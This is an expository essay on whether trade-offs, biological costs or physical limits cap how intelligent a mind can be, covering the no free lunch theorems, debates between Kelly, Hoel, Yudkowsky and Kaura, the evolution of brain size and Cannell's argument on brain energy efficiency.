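Kruel and Kelly both use aircraft as an example. Kruel points out that no aircraft comes close to the energy efficiency and manoeuvrability of birds or insects, and he denies that artificial flight has ever been far superior to natural flight. Kelly describes a propeller on a fixed wing as a way of flying unknown in nature, and he expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that are just as alien. Both descriptions fit an airliner, which lacks a dragonfly's agility but carries hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly. A trade-off made the airliner worse than animals in some respects, but it still far surpasses them in the respects its buyers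 pay for.

### What the no free lunch theorem states

Kelly relies on an engineering maxim, but Hoel also cites a mathematical result, the *no free lunch theorem* from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). The theorem concerns the search for good solutions when the only way to learn about a problem is to try possible solutions one at a time.

Let X be a finite set of points to search and Y a finite set of values. A problem is a function f that gives every point a value. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the points tried so far, with their values, and returns a new point to try. After m tries, the searcher has an ordered list d of m values. Write P(d | f, m, A) for the probability that algorithm A produces that list on problem f. Then for any two algorithms A and B, and any list d,

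Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B),

where each sum runs over all possible problems f. It follows that any score based only on the values found has the same average for A as for B.

The smallest interesting case has two points, left and right, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are four possible problems. Suppose the searcher gets one try to find a 1.

| Values (left, right) | Found by trying left first | Found by trying right first |
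|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each order does better on one problem, and they tie on the other two. After a second try both searchers have seen every point, so they tie again. The same happens with more points. When every function is equally likely, the values already seen carry no information about the rest, so no rule for choosing the next point can help.

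The theorem is an odd choice to support an argument about cost, because Wolpert and Macready count only the number of distinct points tried and ignore running time. Their result would hold even for a mind with free and unlimited computing power. The trade-off is between performance on one set of problems and performance on another. It doesn't involve energy or money, so nobody can use it to work out when more intelligence would stop being worth the resources it takes.

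Under the No Free Lunch theorems, good and bad methods also perform equally well on average. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of searching for the lowest point of a landscape. Averaged over all landscapes, walking uphill does as well as walking downhill. Similarly, a scientist who always picks the method that tested worst does as well, on average, as one who picks the method that tested best. If the theorems ruled out superintelligence, they would also rule out humans being better problem-solvers than lizards, as one of Hoel's readers remarked.

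### A world with patterns

AI researcher François Chollet cited the no free lunch theorem in a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He mainly argued that the real world is not a random draw from all possible problems. If it were, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would still be as likely to land tails as heads on the next toss, and nobody could learn anything from experience.

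Yudkowsky then ranks several ways of predicting coin flips by how general they are. The narrowest rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and badly wrong for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from what has happened so far. After M heads and N tails, the chance it gives to heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2),

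so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67%. After a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule does almost as well on the 73% coin as the rule made for it, and it can also handle the 7% coin. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every flip.

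This example matters for the trade-off view because the general rules lose little by being general. The specialist rule does better in the early rounds on the coin it was designed for, but its advantage then almost disappears. Yudkowsky notes that even on a perfectly random coin, the general rules need not do much worse than always guessing 50–50. He adds that people can work on the Moon, though natural selection never prepared them for it, because the Moon follows the same regularities as the Earth.

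In the two-point case, removing one problem is enough to break the tie. If (0, 1) never occurs and the other three problems are equally likely, going left finds a 1 on the first try two-thirds of the time, while going right does so only one-third of the time. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, every algorithm ties if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling a problem's values among the points always produces a problem in the set. The three remaining problems don't meet this condition, because swapping the values of (1, 0) gives the missing (0, 1).

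Closed sets are extremely rare. With ten points and two values, there are 1,024 problems and about 10^308 possible sets of problems, of which only 2,047 are closed. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed.

Wolpert treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool and denies that it describes the world. But he warns that an uneven world doesn't by itself favour any particular algorithm. For example, if (0, 0) and (1, 1) each had a 40% chance and the two mixed problems 10% each, each searcher would still find a 1 half the time. An algorithm does well when it suits the problems it is used on. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires that a general learner can pick up the world's regularities. The success of science across so many subjects is good evidence that it can.

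### What the looser principle can show

Hoel sees part of this difficulty. He writes that he doesn't want "to rely directly on the math", because the theorem covers all possible problems without weighing them by how likely they are. He relies instead on what he calls a No Free Lunch principle, that adapting an organism or a network to do one thing handicaps it at something else. He says a mutation that raises fitness in the present environment will "often, perhaps always" lower it in others.

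Experiments support the claim that such trade-offs occur often. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, Legros and Koella (2010) let a parasite evolve for 13 generations on one of four genetically uniform lines of mosquito, on a mixture of all four, or on the four in alternation. Parasites that had evolved on a single line infected that line best and the others worst. Those exposed to all four had moderate success on each, as Hoel would predict.

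The claim that trade-offs always apply has much weaker support. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, usually lose fitness on other hosts when they adapt to one. Yet *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports that in several studies where phages and bacteria evolved together, the phages came to infect a wider range of hosts. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, describe trade-offs as the usual explanation for specialists but caution that they "may be far from universal". *Nonadaptive host‐use specificity in tropical armored scale insects* reports that evidence of genetic trade-offs between diets is scarce in plant-eating insects, though such trade-offs may be hard to detect.

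If the trade-off were universal, there would be a *frontier*, a set of designs that nobody could improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Hoel's principle implies that a frontier exists, but not that humans are on it or that it stays in place as resources grow.

This can be illustrated with an invented example in which minds have only two skills, and the level of each skill is the square root of the computing power devoted to it.

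| Mind | Computing power | First skill | Second skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generalist | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Small specialist | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Large generalist | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Large specialist | 8 | 2.83 | 0 |

Hoel's principle holds here, because for any given amount of computing power, the specialist is best at its own skill and no mind is best at everything. But the large generalist is better than both small minds at both skills. Hoel's argument that specialists outcompete generalists applies to minds with similar resources, and a machine may have far more resources than a brain.

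The superorganism is the wrong standard for a similar reason. It has to beat every species at that species' speciality, whereas a superintelligence, as usually defined, only has to beat humans at nearly all the tasks that matter. It could do that and still lose to a chess program at chess. The looser principle does support the prediction that there will be many kinds of artificial mind, with specialists wherever a job is valuable enough to justify building one, but we can infer hardly anything from it about how capable the best general mind could be.

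### The corkscrew and the computer

A reader raised several of these points with Hoel in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective. The reader agreed that any AI must eventually face trade-offs, but saw no evidence that this would happen on a human scale. Speed also has an upper bound, the speed of light, and machines can be very fast by human standards while staying well below it. (Light travels more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter.) The reader added that software is flexible, so an AI could temporarily reshape itself to suit its task.

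Hoel compared this to a fantasist who is told that no single tool can do everything specialized tools can. The fantasist answers that you can just strap a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and keep adding tools. Hoel thought that combining the tools in software would not make the idea work.

The reader replied that bolting tools together fails because each one adds weight and expense, and there are a great many possible tools. A computer doesn't have this problem. An AI doesn't need any chess-specific circuits in advance, because it can write and run a chess program when it needs to play. Likewise, a key-copying machine can copy an enormous number of different keys without containing a separate machine for each.

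The reader's argument is stronger, partly because people already get around their own trade-offs in the same way, by building tools. Nobody can calculate like a calculator, but people used their general intelligence to invent one. Hoel could answer that writing a good chess program takes time and skill, and that running it takes computing power. That is true, but the AI uses most of these resources only when it needs the program, whereas an animal has to grow an organ and carry it all the time.

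In his comment about the corkscrew, Hoel also limited his claim. He distinguished "superhuman intelligence", which Einstein had in comparison with many people, from superintelligence, which he described as an omniscient genie capable of infinite self-improvement. In reply, the reader also asked how an "effectively infinite" AI would differ from one ten orders of magnitude smarter than us. The reader suggested that there may be no single best intelligence, only a large class of comparable ones with different balances of strengths, all far above us.

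Hoel's narrower claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't answer most of what people wanted to know. His own essay starts with a more modest definition of a superintelligence as, at minimum, an entity that makes humans seem like children, and the argument from trade-offs doesn't rule out such an entity.

### General models and specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make the most developed recent case for specialists. They argue that a system with finite energy has less energy for each task as the number of tasks grows, until the share per task approaches zero. They also point to *negative transfer*, where training a network on one task harms its performance on another because the two compete for the same capacity.

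Chess is the clearest example that Goldfeder and colleagues give. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but dedicated chess programs play far better than he does and are no longer very hard to write. They also still play better than language models. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and it made dramatic gains by concentrating on that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system asked to predict protein shapes and also fold laundry would predict the shapes less well than a specialist, unless it developed specialized internal parts.

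That exception brings Goldfeder and colleagues close to the position of Hoel's reader. Some large models already send each query to only a few of their internal parts, which Goldfeder and colleagues describe as internal specialization. Their argument about energy assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next, although they accept that when tasks share a structure, learning one can improve performance on another. They use chess and proteins as illustrations but don't report an experiment that gives a specialist and a generalist the same resources.

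They don't infer a ceiling near the human level either. They propose that the field aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. They and Kelly start from much the same trade-off but expect very different results.

LeCun had already argued in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" but accepted that the no free lunch theorem constrains any finite system in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with their limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides can be right, because that fraction may include nearly every problem that anyone cares about.

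General models have become much stronger than Hoel's essay anticipated. A comment Willison (2026) posted on his weblog contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaFold, each trained for a particular purpose, with language models, whose training unexpectedly produced general abilities. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says that today's models are strong at code and maths and that their reasoning keeps getting more general, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He thinks they still cannot learn from experience. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*

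These models weaken one of Hoel's main pieces of evidence, that it is hard to get a network trained on one task to do well on another. Specialized systems still seem to be better at tasks with a narrow, well-defined goal, such as chess. But a single model can be very good at several tasks if they have a lot in common, as writing, programming and mathematics apparently do.

### Where Kelly and Hoel stand now

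Kelly admitted in 2017 that he could be wrong and put the chance of "some kind of AI singularity" above zero. He still regards intelligence as plural. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he treats it as a compound and identifies continuous learning as an element that AI lacks, which he considers a major reason AI agents had not replaced human workers in 2026. In an undated post on The Technium, he predicts that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly expect machine intelligence to grow in a plural and social way rather than into one titanic mind.

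None of this implies that minds can't go far beyond the human level. A group can be smarter than any of its members, however smart those members are, and a mind's lack of an ability reflects a trade-off only if adding that ability would make its other abilities worse.

In a note added to the 2017 essay, Hoel also concedes that single agents now do very well at several tasks without switching between modules, and he expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime. He still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible. In the essay he called the risk from superintelligent AI "radically overblown", but in February 2023 he wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I am Bing, and I am evil* that general AI had arrived in a very early form and threatened humanity's existence. He was still unsure about runaway self-improvement, but he no longer thought the threat depended on it. In September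 2026, he subtitled an essay "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". Such a ban would have little point if trade-offs kept machines near the human level, though he can support it and still believe that no machine will ever be omniscient.

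## The view that the costs belong to biology

Kelly and Hoel think trade-offs limit every mind somewhere. Even if they are right, the trade-offs that stopped human brains from becoming more intelligent could be peculiar to living bodies. An early source for this idea is *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a speculative guide to making people more intelligent through brain surgery. Yudkowsky offered a rule to anyone who wanted to try: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery briefly makes the mouse, and then a man, brilliant.

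If a single mutation could make people far more intelligent with no drawback, some ancestor would probably have had it, and it would have spread. Yudkowsky infers that the brain is at a *local optimum*, a design that every small change makes worse even if some larger set of changes would make it better. A simple change that greatly raises intelligence must therefore do some harm that would have outweighed the gain for our ancestors. Yudkowsky expects other abilities to suffer, because more neurons for one task leave fewer for the rest, and being better at chess would not have made up for failing to notice a tiger.

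The word "simple" matters because small changes are the only ones that natural selection has tested thoroughly. Human DNA allows roughly nine billion single-letter changes, and a population can try most of them over some hundreds of thousands of years. There are tens of billions of billions of possible pairs of changes, so most pairs have never occurred in anyone. An engineer can choose combinations on purpose, and Yudkowsky suggests designing sets of changes that each do harm alone but compensate for one another, which evolution would need aeons to assemble. He compares his rule to Murphy's Law rather than to the speed of light, and thinks people can get round it, though not by accident.

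Algernon's Law has almost no bearing on how intelligent a computer could be, because a computer is not a slightly altered brain. The law might apply to small changes in a network that has finished training, since training would probably have found any single adjustment that helped. According to *What is Algernon's Law?*, some people have stretched the rule into the claim that every biological enhancement must damage some other ability. That claim is too strong even in medicine, since adding iodine to salt greatly improves public health and no mutation could have supplied the iodine.

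### The optimality challenge and its answers

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in the chapter *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this kind of reasoning into a test for medical enhancements. They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way, and they call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to a great engineer and look for cases in which a much worse engineer could still improve on the work. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, revised the chapter and renamed two of its three answers to the challenge.

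One answer is *altered trade-offs*, meaning that costs or benefits now differ from those under which the trait evolved. Our ancestors often went hungry, so they benefited from craving rich food and storing fat. People with a reliable food supply would be healthier with weaker cravings. A drug that weakened these cravings would not have to be better engineered than the body, because adjusting a system to new conditions takes less skill than designing it.

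*Evolutionary incapacity* means that natural selection could not produce the design, however good it is. A titanium skeleton might have helped our ancestors, but no organism can join microscopic metal crystals into a solid piece. Bostrom and colleagues add that natural selection must also have been unable to produce the same effect in another way. Otherwise, we would still need to explain why it didn't.

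The remaining answer, *value discordance*, is that evolution selected for something other than what we want. Many people want to decide when to have children, but ancestors who could switch off their fertility at will would probably have left fewer descendants. It is therefore not surprising that people had to invent contraception.

When none of the answers fits, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution. Drugs such as modafinil keep people awake, but sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, so nobody can tell whether the old trade-off still holds. Hills and Hertwig raise a similar doubt about memory in *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already*, asking why evolution has not already made a seemingly trivial molecular change that would improve it. Bostrom and colleagues mention that some mice genetically engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

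For artificial minds, the challenge is to explain why no animal has evolved a far more capable mind if one would be worth having. Any of the three answers would weaken the argument from biological cost. If the trade-offs have changed, machines do not face the same costs and benefits that animals did. If evolution could not reach the design, it may be absent for reasons unrelated to cost. If evolution selected for something other than what developers want, a faculty that added too few offspring to evolve may still be worth its cost to a developer.

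### What limits a human brain

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or some 400 kilocalories of food a day. In a newborn it accounts for about 60% of the body's metabolism, and a fetus competes with its mother for the nutrients its brain needs to grow. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that a treatment that slightly prolongs brain growth in infancy might benefit people who have plenty to eat, even though it would have harmed their ancestors. A data centre needs electricity rather than food, and its owner can buy more for as long as the results justify the bill. One that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

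The birth canal also limits the brain. Walking upright restricts the width of the pelvis, and before modern obstetrics this kept newborns' heads small. The brain could have grown more after birth, but a longer period of immaturity was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now. Caesarean sections have partly removed the limit for people, and a data centre has no such limit, since its owner can add processors at any time. If the pelvis stopped human brains from growing larger, we can infer little from their size about whether more intelligence would have been worth the food.

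Brains may compete with other tissues too. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* puts the brain's energy use at about 22 times that of the same amount of muscle. Yet humans evolved large brains without a matching rise in resting energy use per kilogram of body weight. Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, proposed that as our ancestors' diet improved, a smaller gut was enough to digest it, and the energy saved could support a larger brain.

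Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested this on 100 species of mammal, including 23 primates. After allowing for fat-free body mass, they found that guts and other energy-intensive organs were no smaller in species with larger brains, and concluded that the hypothesis was wrong. Species with larger brains did have smaller fat stores. Navarrete and her colleagues see brains and fat as alternative protections against starvation, because an animal can either find food more cleverly or live off its reserves. They suggest that humans supported their brains with a steadier food supply and by using less energy on movement, growth and reproduction.

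Later results are mixed. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, those with larger brains tend to have smaller guts. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, scanned 70 women of South Asian ancestry and estimated how the body's investment in the brain affects its investment in other organs and muscle. The estimate was −0.41, which would mean a trade-off, but its 95% interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so there may be none. The researchers could not include the gut, because its movements blur the scans. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes another possibility, that animals with larger brains take in more energy.

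The dispute over where the brain's energy came from concerns guts and fat stores, which a data centre does not have. But its owner has a budget, and money spent on processors cannot also be spent on memory or cooling. Machines therefore also involve competition for a shared resource, but nobody can work out from measurements of fish or mammals how much of one component an owner must give up to get more of another.

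Other limits come from the brain's wiring. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura explains why neither smaller neurons nor a larger brain would be an easy improvement. Smaller neurons can sit closer together, which seems to help with complex information. But the ion channels in a neuron's membrane sometimes open by chance, and in a small enough neuron these openings set off false signals. According to Kaura, the neurons of the human cortex are already close to that size. A larger brain needs longer connections, and axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are slow. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, while light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time.

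Data centres also face noise and delay, but to different degrees. Digital circuits restore each signal to a clear 0 or 1 as they pass it on, and computers can detect and correct many of the remaining errors. Signals also travel faster in a data centre than in a brain, so it can be far larger than a skull with the same delay, although its processors are so fast that even a short delay leaves them idle some of the time. Kaura lists heat as another limit on the brain. Heat is a serious problem for data centres too, but they can use pumps and chillers that no animal could grow.

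### An eye in three parts

A design can bring a large net benefit and still never evolve. In *Studies on Slack* (2020), Scott Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals where an eye needs three parts. The parts have to evolve in order, and each requires its own series of rare mutations. Each part makes the animal need 1% more food, and none is useful until all three are present. Suppose also that a complete eye lets the animal find 20% more food.

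| Parts present | Extra food needed | Extra food found | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 1% | 0% | −1% |
| Two | 2% | 0% | −2% |
| Three | 3% | 20% | +17% |

On this planet, a complete eye would be well worth its biological cost, but animals with only one or two of the parts tend to die out before the third appears. A visitor who applied the argument from biological cost would wrongly conclude that eyes aren't worth having.

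Alexander argues that the eye is more likely to evolve where competition is weak and chance matters more. The formula that Rétaux and Casane used for cavefish shows how large the effect can be. If needing 1% more food lowers fitness by 1%, the first part is 0.58 times as likely as a neutral mutation to take over a population of 25 breeding animals, but only 0.00045 times as likely in a population of 250. The second part then faces similar odds. The first part only needs to survive in one line of descent until the second arises, even if it never takes over, but strong competition makes that unlikely too.

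Alexander acknowledges that biologists think each stage in the evolution of the eye on Earth was useful in itself. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the human appendix as a possible real case of a trap like this. Before surgery and antibiotics, appendicitis was often fatal, so people might have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection may have blocked the gradual shrinking that would have removed it.

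Selection may also have had too little time to improve human intelligence further. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% and starts in 0.01% of a population takes about 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. A reply to the LessWrong question *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* puts the origin of language at only 50,000–150,000 years ago. If language made intelligence much more valuable, human brains may still have been adapting to the change when people began building computers.

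An engineer doesn't need the intermediate stages to be useful and can install all three parts at once. Gradient descent also moves in small steps and might miss such a design, but engineers can change a network's structure by hand before training. However, anyone can claim that evolution could not reach a missing trait, much as Gould and Lewontin's opponents could always claim that a trait was useful. Such a claim needs evidence about the intermediate stages, and nobody has evidence for higher intelligence as specific as the evidence about the appendix.

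### Selection for reproduction in groups

Natural selection acted on intelligence only through its effect on reproduction. Human ancestors lived in groups, where one person's good idea could benefit everyone. Suppose that in a band of 50 people, a mutation makes its carrier inventive enough to raise everybody's food supply by 2%, but the carrier's larger brain uses 3% more food. The carrier ends up 1% worse off, while each of the other 49 is 2% better off. The band gains about 33 times the extra food that the larger brain uses, yet selection within the band works against the mutation. Benefits to the carrier's relatives, or competition with other bands, might partly reverse this.

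Replies to the LessWrong question call this free-riding, since an individual can save the calories and rely on the intelligence of others. A company that ran the inventive mind and sold its ideas could keep much more of the return, so it might pay for a good deal more intelligence than selection favoured, even if intelligence required as many resources as it did in our ancestors.

Free-riding also rewards skills that add little to anyone's understanding of the world. Kaura points out that a likeable person can often get more from a clever group than by working things out alone. Yudkowsky adds that winning an argument helped our ancestors whether or not they were right, and he suspects that the brain has special machinery for explaining away the flaws in one's own case. Selection could also hold back traits that would have been good for the group. Bostrom and colleagues give compassion as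 an example. An unusually compassionate person might have made life better for everyone nearby, but would have found it harder to threaten enemies convincingly and might have given away too much.

Developers do not select purely for intelligence either. They also want products that are cheap, fast and pleasant to use, and a slightly less capable model may sell better. Value discordance is a good reason to doubt that the human level of intelligence is best for a machine, but the best level for a product could be well below the highest anyone could build.

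### The case for expensive organic brains

Kaura combines all three answers into a reply to Kelly and Hoel. Kaura concedes that no mind can solve every problem or be the best at everything, and that a machine's intelligence need not grow exponentially, but thinks a machine could still be far better than people at the tasks that matter for predicting and changing the world.

The essay's main argument uses Hoel's No Free Lunch principle against his own conclusion. If being good at one thing makes a mind worse at others, then the human brain is already heavily limited by having to keep a body alive, find a mate and manage relationships in a group, all on a structure that evolution patched together from older ones. A machine could do without most of these abilities and would have more capacity for everything else. It is uncertain how much capacity this would free, because a machine trained on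 human writing may learn a great deal about human social life whether it needs to or not.

Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, most of them linked so that raising one lowers another. Kaura objects that in most people abilities rise and fall together, and that some savants have an extraordinary gift and no notable deficit. Such people would be hard to explain if the trade-offs were built into thinking itself. But a positive correlation between people's abilities doesn't rule out trade-offs within each person. Rich people tend to have bigger houses and better cars, although anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. Intelligence may work similarly. One reply to the LessWrong question suggests that more than half of the differences in IQ between people in the same country may come from mutations that bring no advantage. People with fewer such mutations could then do better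 at everything and still face trade-offs.

Kaura's argument about cooperation is more persuasive. Nearly everything impressive that people have achieved took many minds, which have to work together through speech and writing, and these are slow and vague. Each person also spends years learning much the same things as everyone else. The parts of an artificial system could exchange information directly, with much less duplication. Even so, human civilization comes fairly close to the superorganism that Hoel thought nobody could build. Tardigrades can survive disasters that would kill us, but they could not stop people from clearing them out of a square kilometre. Kaura concludes that there could probably be minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of mice or ants.

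### When the known limits are gone

The LessWrong questioner listed the calories a brain needs, the birth canal and evolution's reliance on slight variations of an existing design, and still doubted that returns would hold up far beyond the human peak. One reply is that the biological constraints are huge, so without them the point of diminishing returns will lie "much past humans". But the size of a removed constraint does not determine how far away the next one is. If food stopped human brains at a level of 1, another limit that machines share could lie at 1.1 or at 1,000, and human brains would be the same either way. Kaura also admits that we do not know where the trade-offs for artificial systems lie.

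To predict where machine intelligence would stop growing, we need to know the benefit of additional intelligence as well as its cost. Suppose that brains stopped growing at an intelligence level of n = 1, where marginal benefit equalled marginal cost, and that a machine's marginal cost is one-fiftieth as high. If every doubling of intelligence adds the same benefit, so that B(n) = b ln n for some constant b, the stopping point rises from 1 to 50. If the benefit levels off instead, as in B(n) = b(1 − e^(−n)), the stopping point rises only to about 4.9. Both curves are consistent with brains having stopped at 1, so that fact alone doesn't determine where a machine would stop.

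It's hard to say which kind of curve is more realistic, because that depends on what the intelligence is for. The questioner considers a mind that keeps halving its error rate. Its accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5% and 93.75%, so each improvement adds less than the one before. A commenter replies that small gains in accuracy can matter a lot in a long chain of reasoning. A mind that gets each step right 99% of the time can take about 10 steps before its chance of a mistake passes 10%. At 99.9% it can take about 105, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it make plans about ten times as long.

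Supporters of the biological view can still reply that it would be a strange coincidence if an unrelated limit on intelligence lay just above the human level. If food supply and pelvis width determined where brains stopped growing, nothing about intelligence itself makes that level special. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can go at least somewhat beyond ours. The argument is much weaker if brains stopped growing because more intelligence would barely have helped with the problems our ancestors faced, since it might then also add little to machines' performance on similar problems.

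Other replies to the question cite experience with AI. One mentions a professional artist who spent three days on an image and then judged that the image generator Midjourney had produced a better one in under a minute. Examples like this are evidence that the human level is not a natural stopping point for particular tasks, but they do not show where the stopping point is. Predicting that would require knowing the limits set by physics and by the tasks themselves, and how much a machine's owner has to pay for each further improvement.

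## The view that physics and shared problems constrain every mind

Some limits on brains come from physics, mathematics or the task itself, so they would apply to anything that thinks. No signal can travel faster than light, whether it starts in a neuron or a processor. No method of sorting ten cards by comparing two at a time can guarantee finishing in fewer than 22 comparisons, and no person or machine can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. On the middle view, a comparison with animals applies to machines when a limit of this kind explains what animals lack, but not when the explanation is a biological constraint such as a narrow pelvis or a shortage of food.

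The shared limit also has to be the one that constrained the animal's evolution. The speed of light applies to brains, but signals in even the fastest nerve fibres are about three million times slower, so it isn't what constrained them. Evolution does sometimes get close to a limit. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) reports that the blowfly's motion-sensitive neurons transmit up to about 90% of the information that theory allows. It is harder to establish whether the whole brain is close to a limit, and the most detailed argument for this is about energy.

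### The least energy for erasing a bit

A bit is a unit of information that can be 0 or 1. To erase one, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the machine become one. Thermodynamics does not let the number of possible states of the world as a whole shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

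E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, or about 300 kelvins, this *Landauer limit* is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

A device that runs on 20 watts, as the brain does, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This limit rises in proportion to the power.

The brain seems to be far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. It has roughly 2 × 10^14 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, and an average synapse handles a signal about once every two seconds, which makes about 10^14 signals a second. For each signal, the brain uses 70 million times the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit.

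### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Jacob Cannell, who helped build the computing marketplace Vast.ai, argued on LessWrong in 2022 that most of this gap disappears once we account for what a synapse has to do.

Cannell starts with reliability. At room temperature, random jostling disturbs any small physical switch. By his figures, a switch that uses only the minimum energy, called the Landauer energy, goes wrong 49% of the time. Using five times the minimum lowers the error rate to 1%, and a dependable switch uses about fifty times the minimum, or one *electronvolt* (1.6 × 10^−19 joules).

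In Cannell's account, a synapse also multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, which is a more complex operation than flipping a switch. It represents both quantities as amounts of electric charge. Random variation blurs small amounts, so he estimates that distinguishing 256 levels, the precision of an 8-bit number, takes about 100,000 charged particles. Even at only a tenth of an electronvolt per particle, 10^14 multiplications a second need about 0.16 watts.

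Wiring also uses energy. Cannell estimates that an ordinary wire or nerve fibre loses about one electronvolt for each nanometre it carries a reliable bit. The brain has around a million kilometres of fibres, which would use roughly a watt if each carried 10 bits a second. He assumes the brain uses 10 watts in total, half the usual figure, and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

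Moving signals is a bigger problem for today's machines. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, keeps most of a large network's connection strengths in separate memory a few centimetres away. Cannell estimates that moving a bit 3 centimetres takes about 3 × 10^−12 joules, a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase it. A network the size of a brain would have to fetch about 10^15 bits for each step, and at 100 steps a second the fetching alone would use 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel.

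Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. A brain-like device that used 10 watts at the speed of neurons would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts at the speed of a chip. When little energy is available, a large, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one.

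If Cannell is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve conventional hardware, and AI will advance more gradually from then on. He also expects economic pressure to make machines more brain-like, with memory and processing in the same place.

### A prize for checking the physics

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found the argument impressive but could not judge it himself, so in 2023 he offered money for technical reviews in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Most of the criticism was about whether Cannell's limits come from physics.

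*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's estimates of the minimum energy that computation requires. A reliable bit does need more than the Landauer energy to hold its value, but a computer can in principle recover the excess when it erases the bit. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method, which represents numbers as amounts of charge, needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

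Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw this energy away at every step, as brains do. Computers that recover it, known as *reversible* computers, may never be practical at room temperature, and he says hardly anyone is working on them. That is a reasonable defence, but his argument then rests on a forecast about engineering, which one good invention could overturn, so it is less secure than an argument from thermodynamics.

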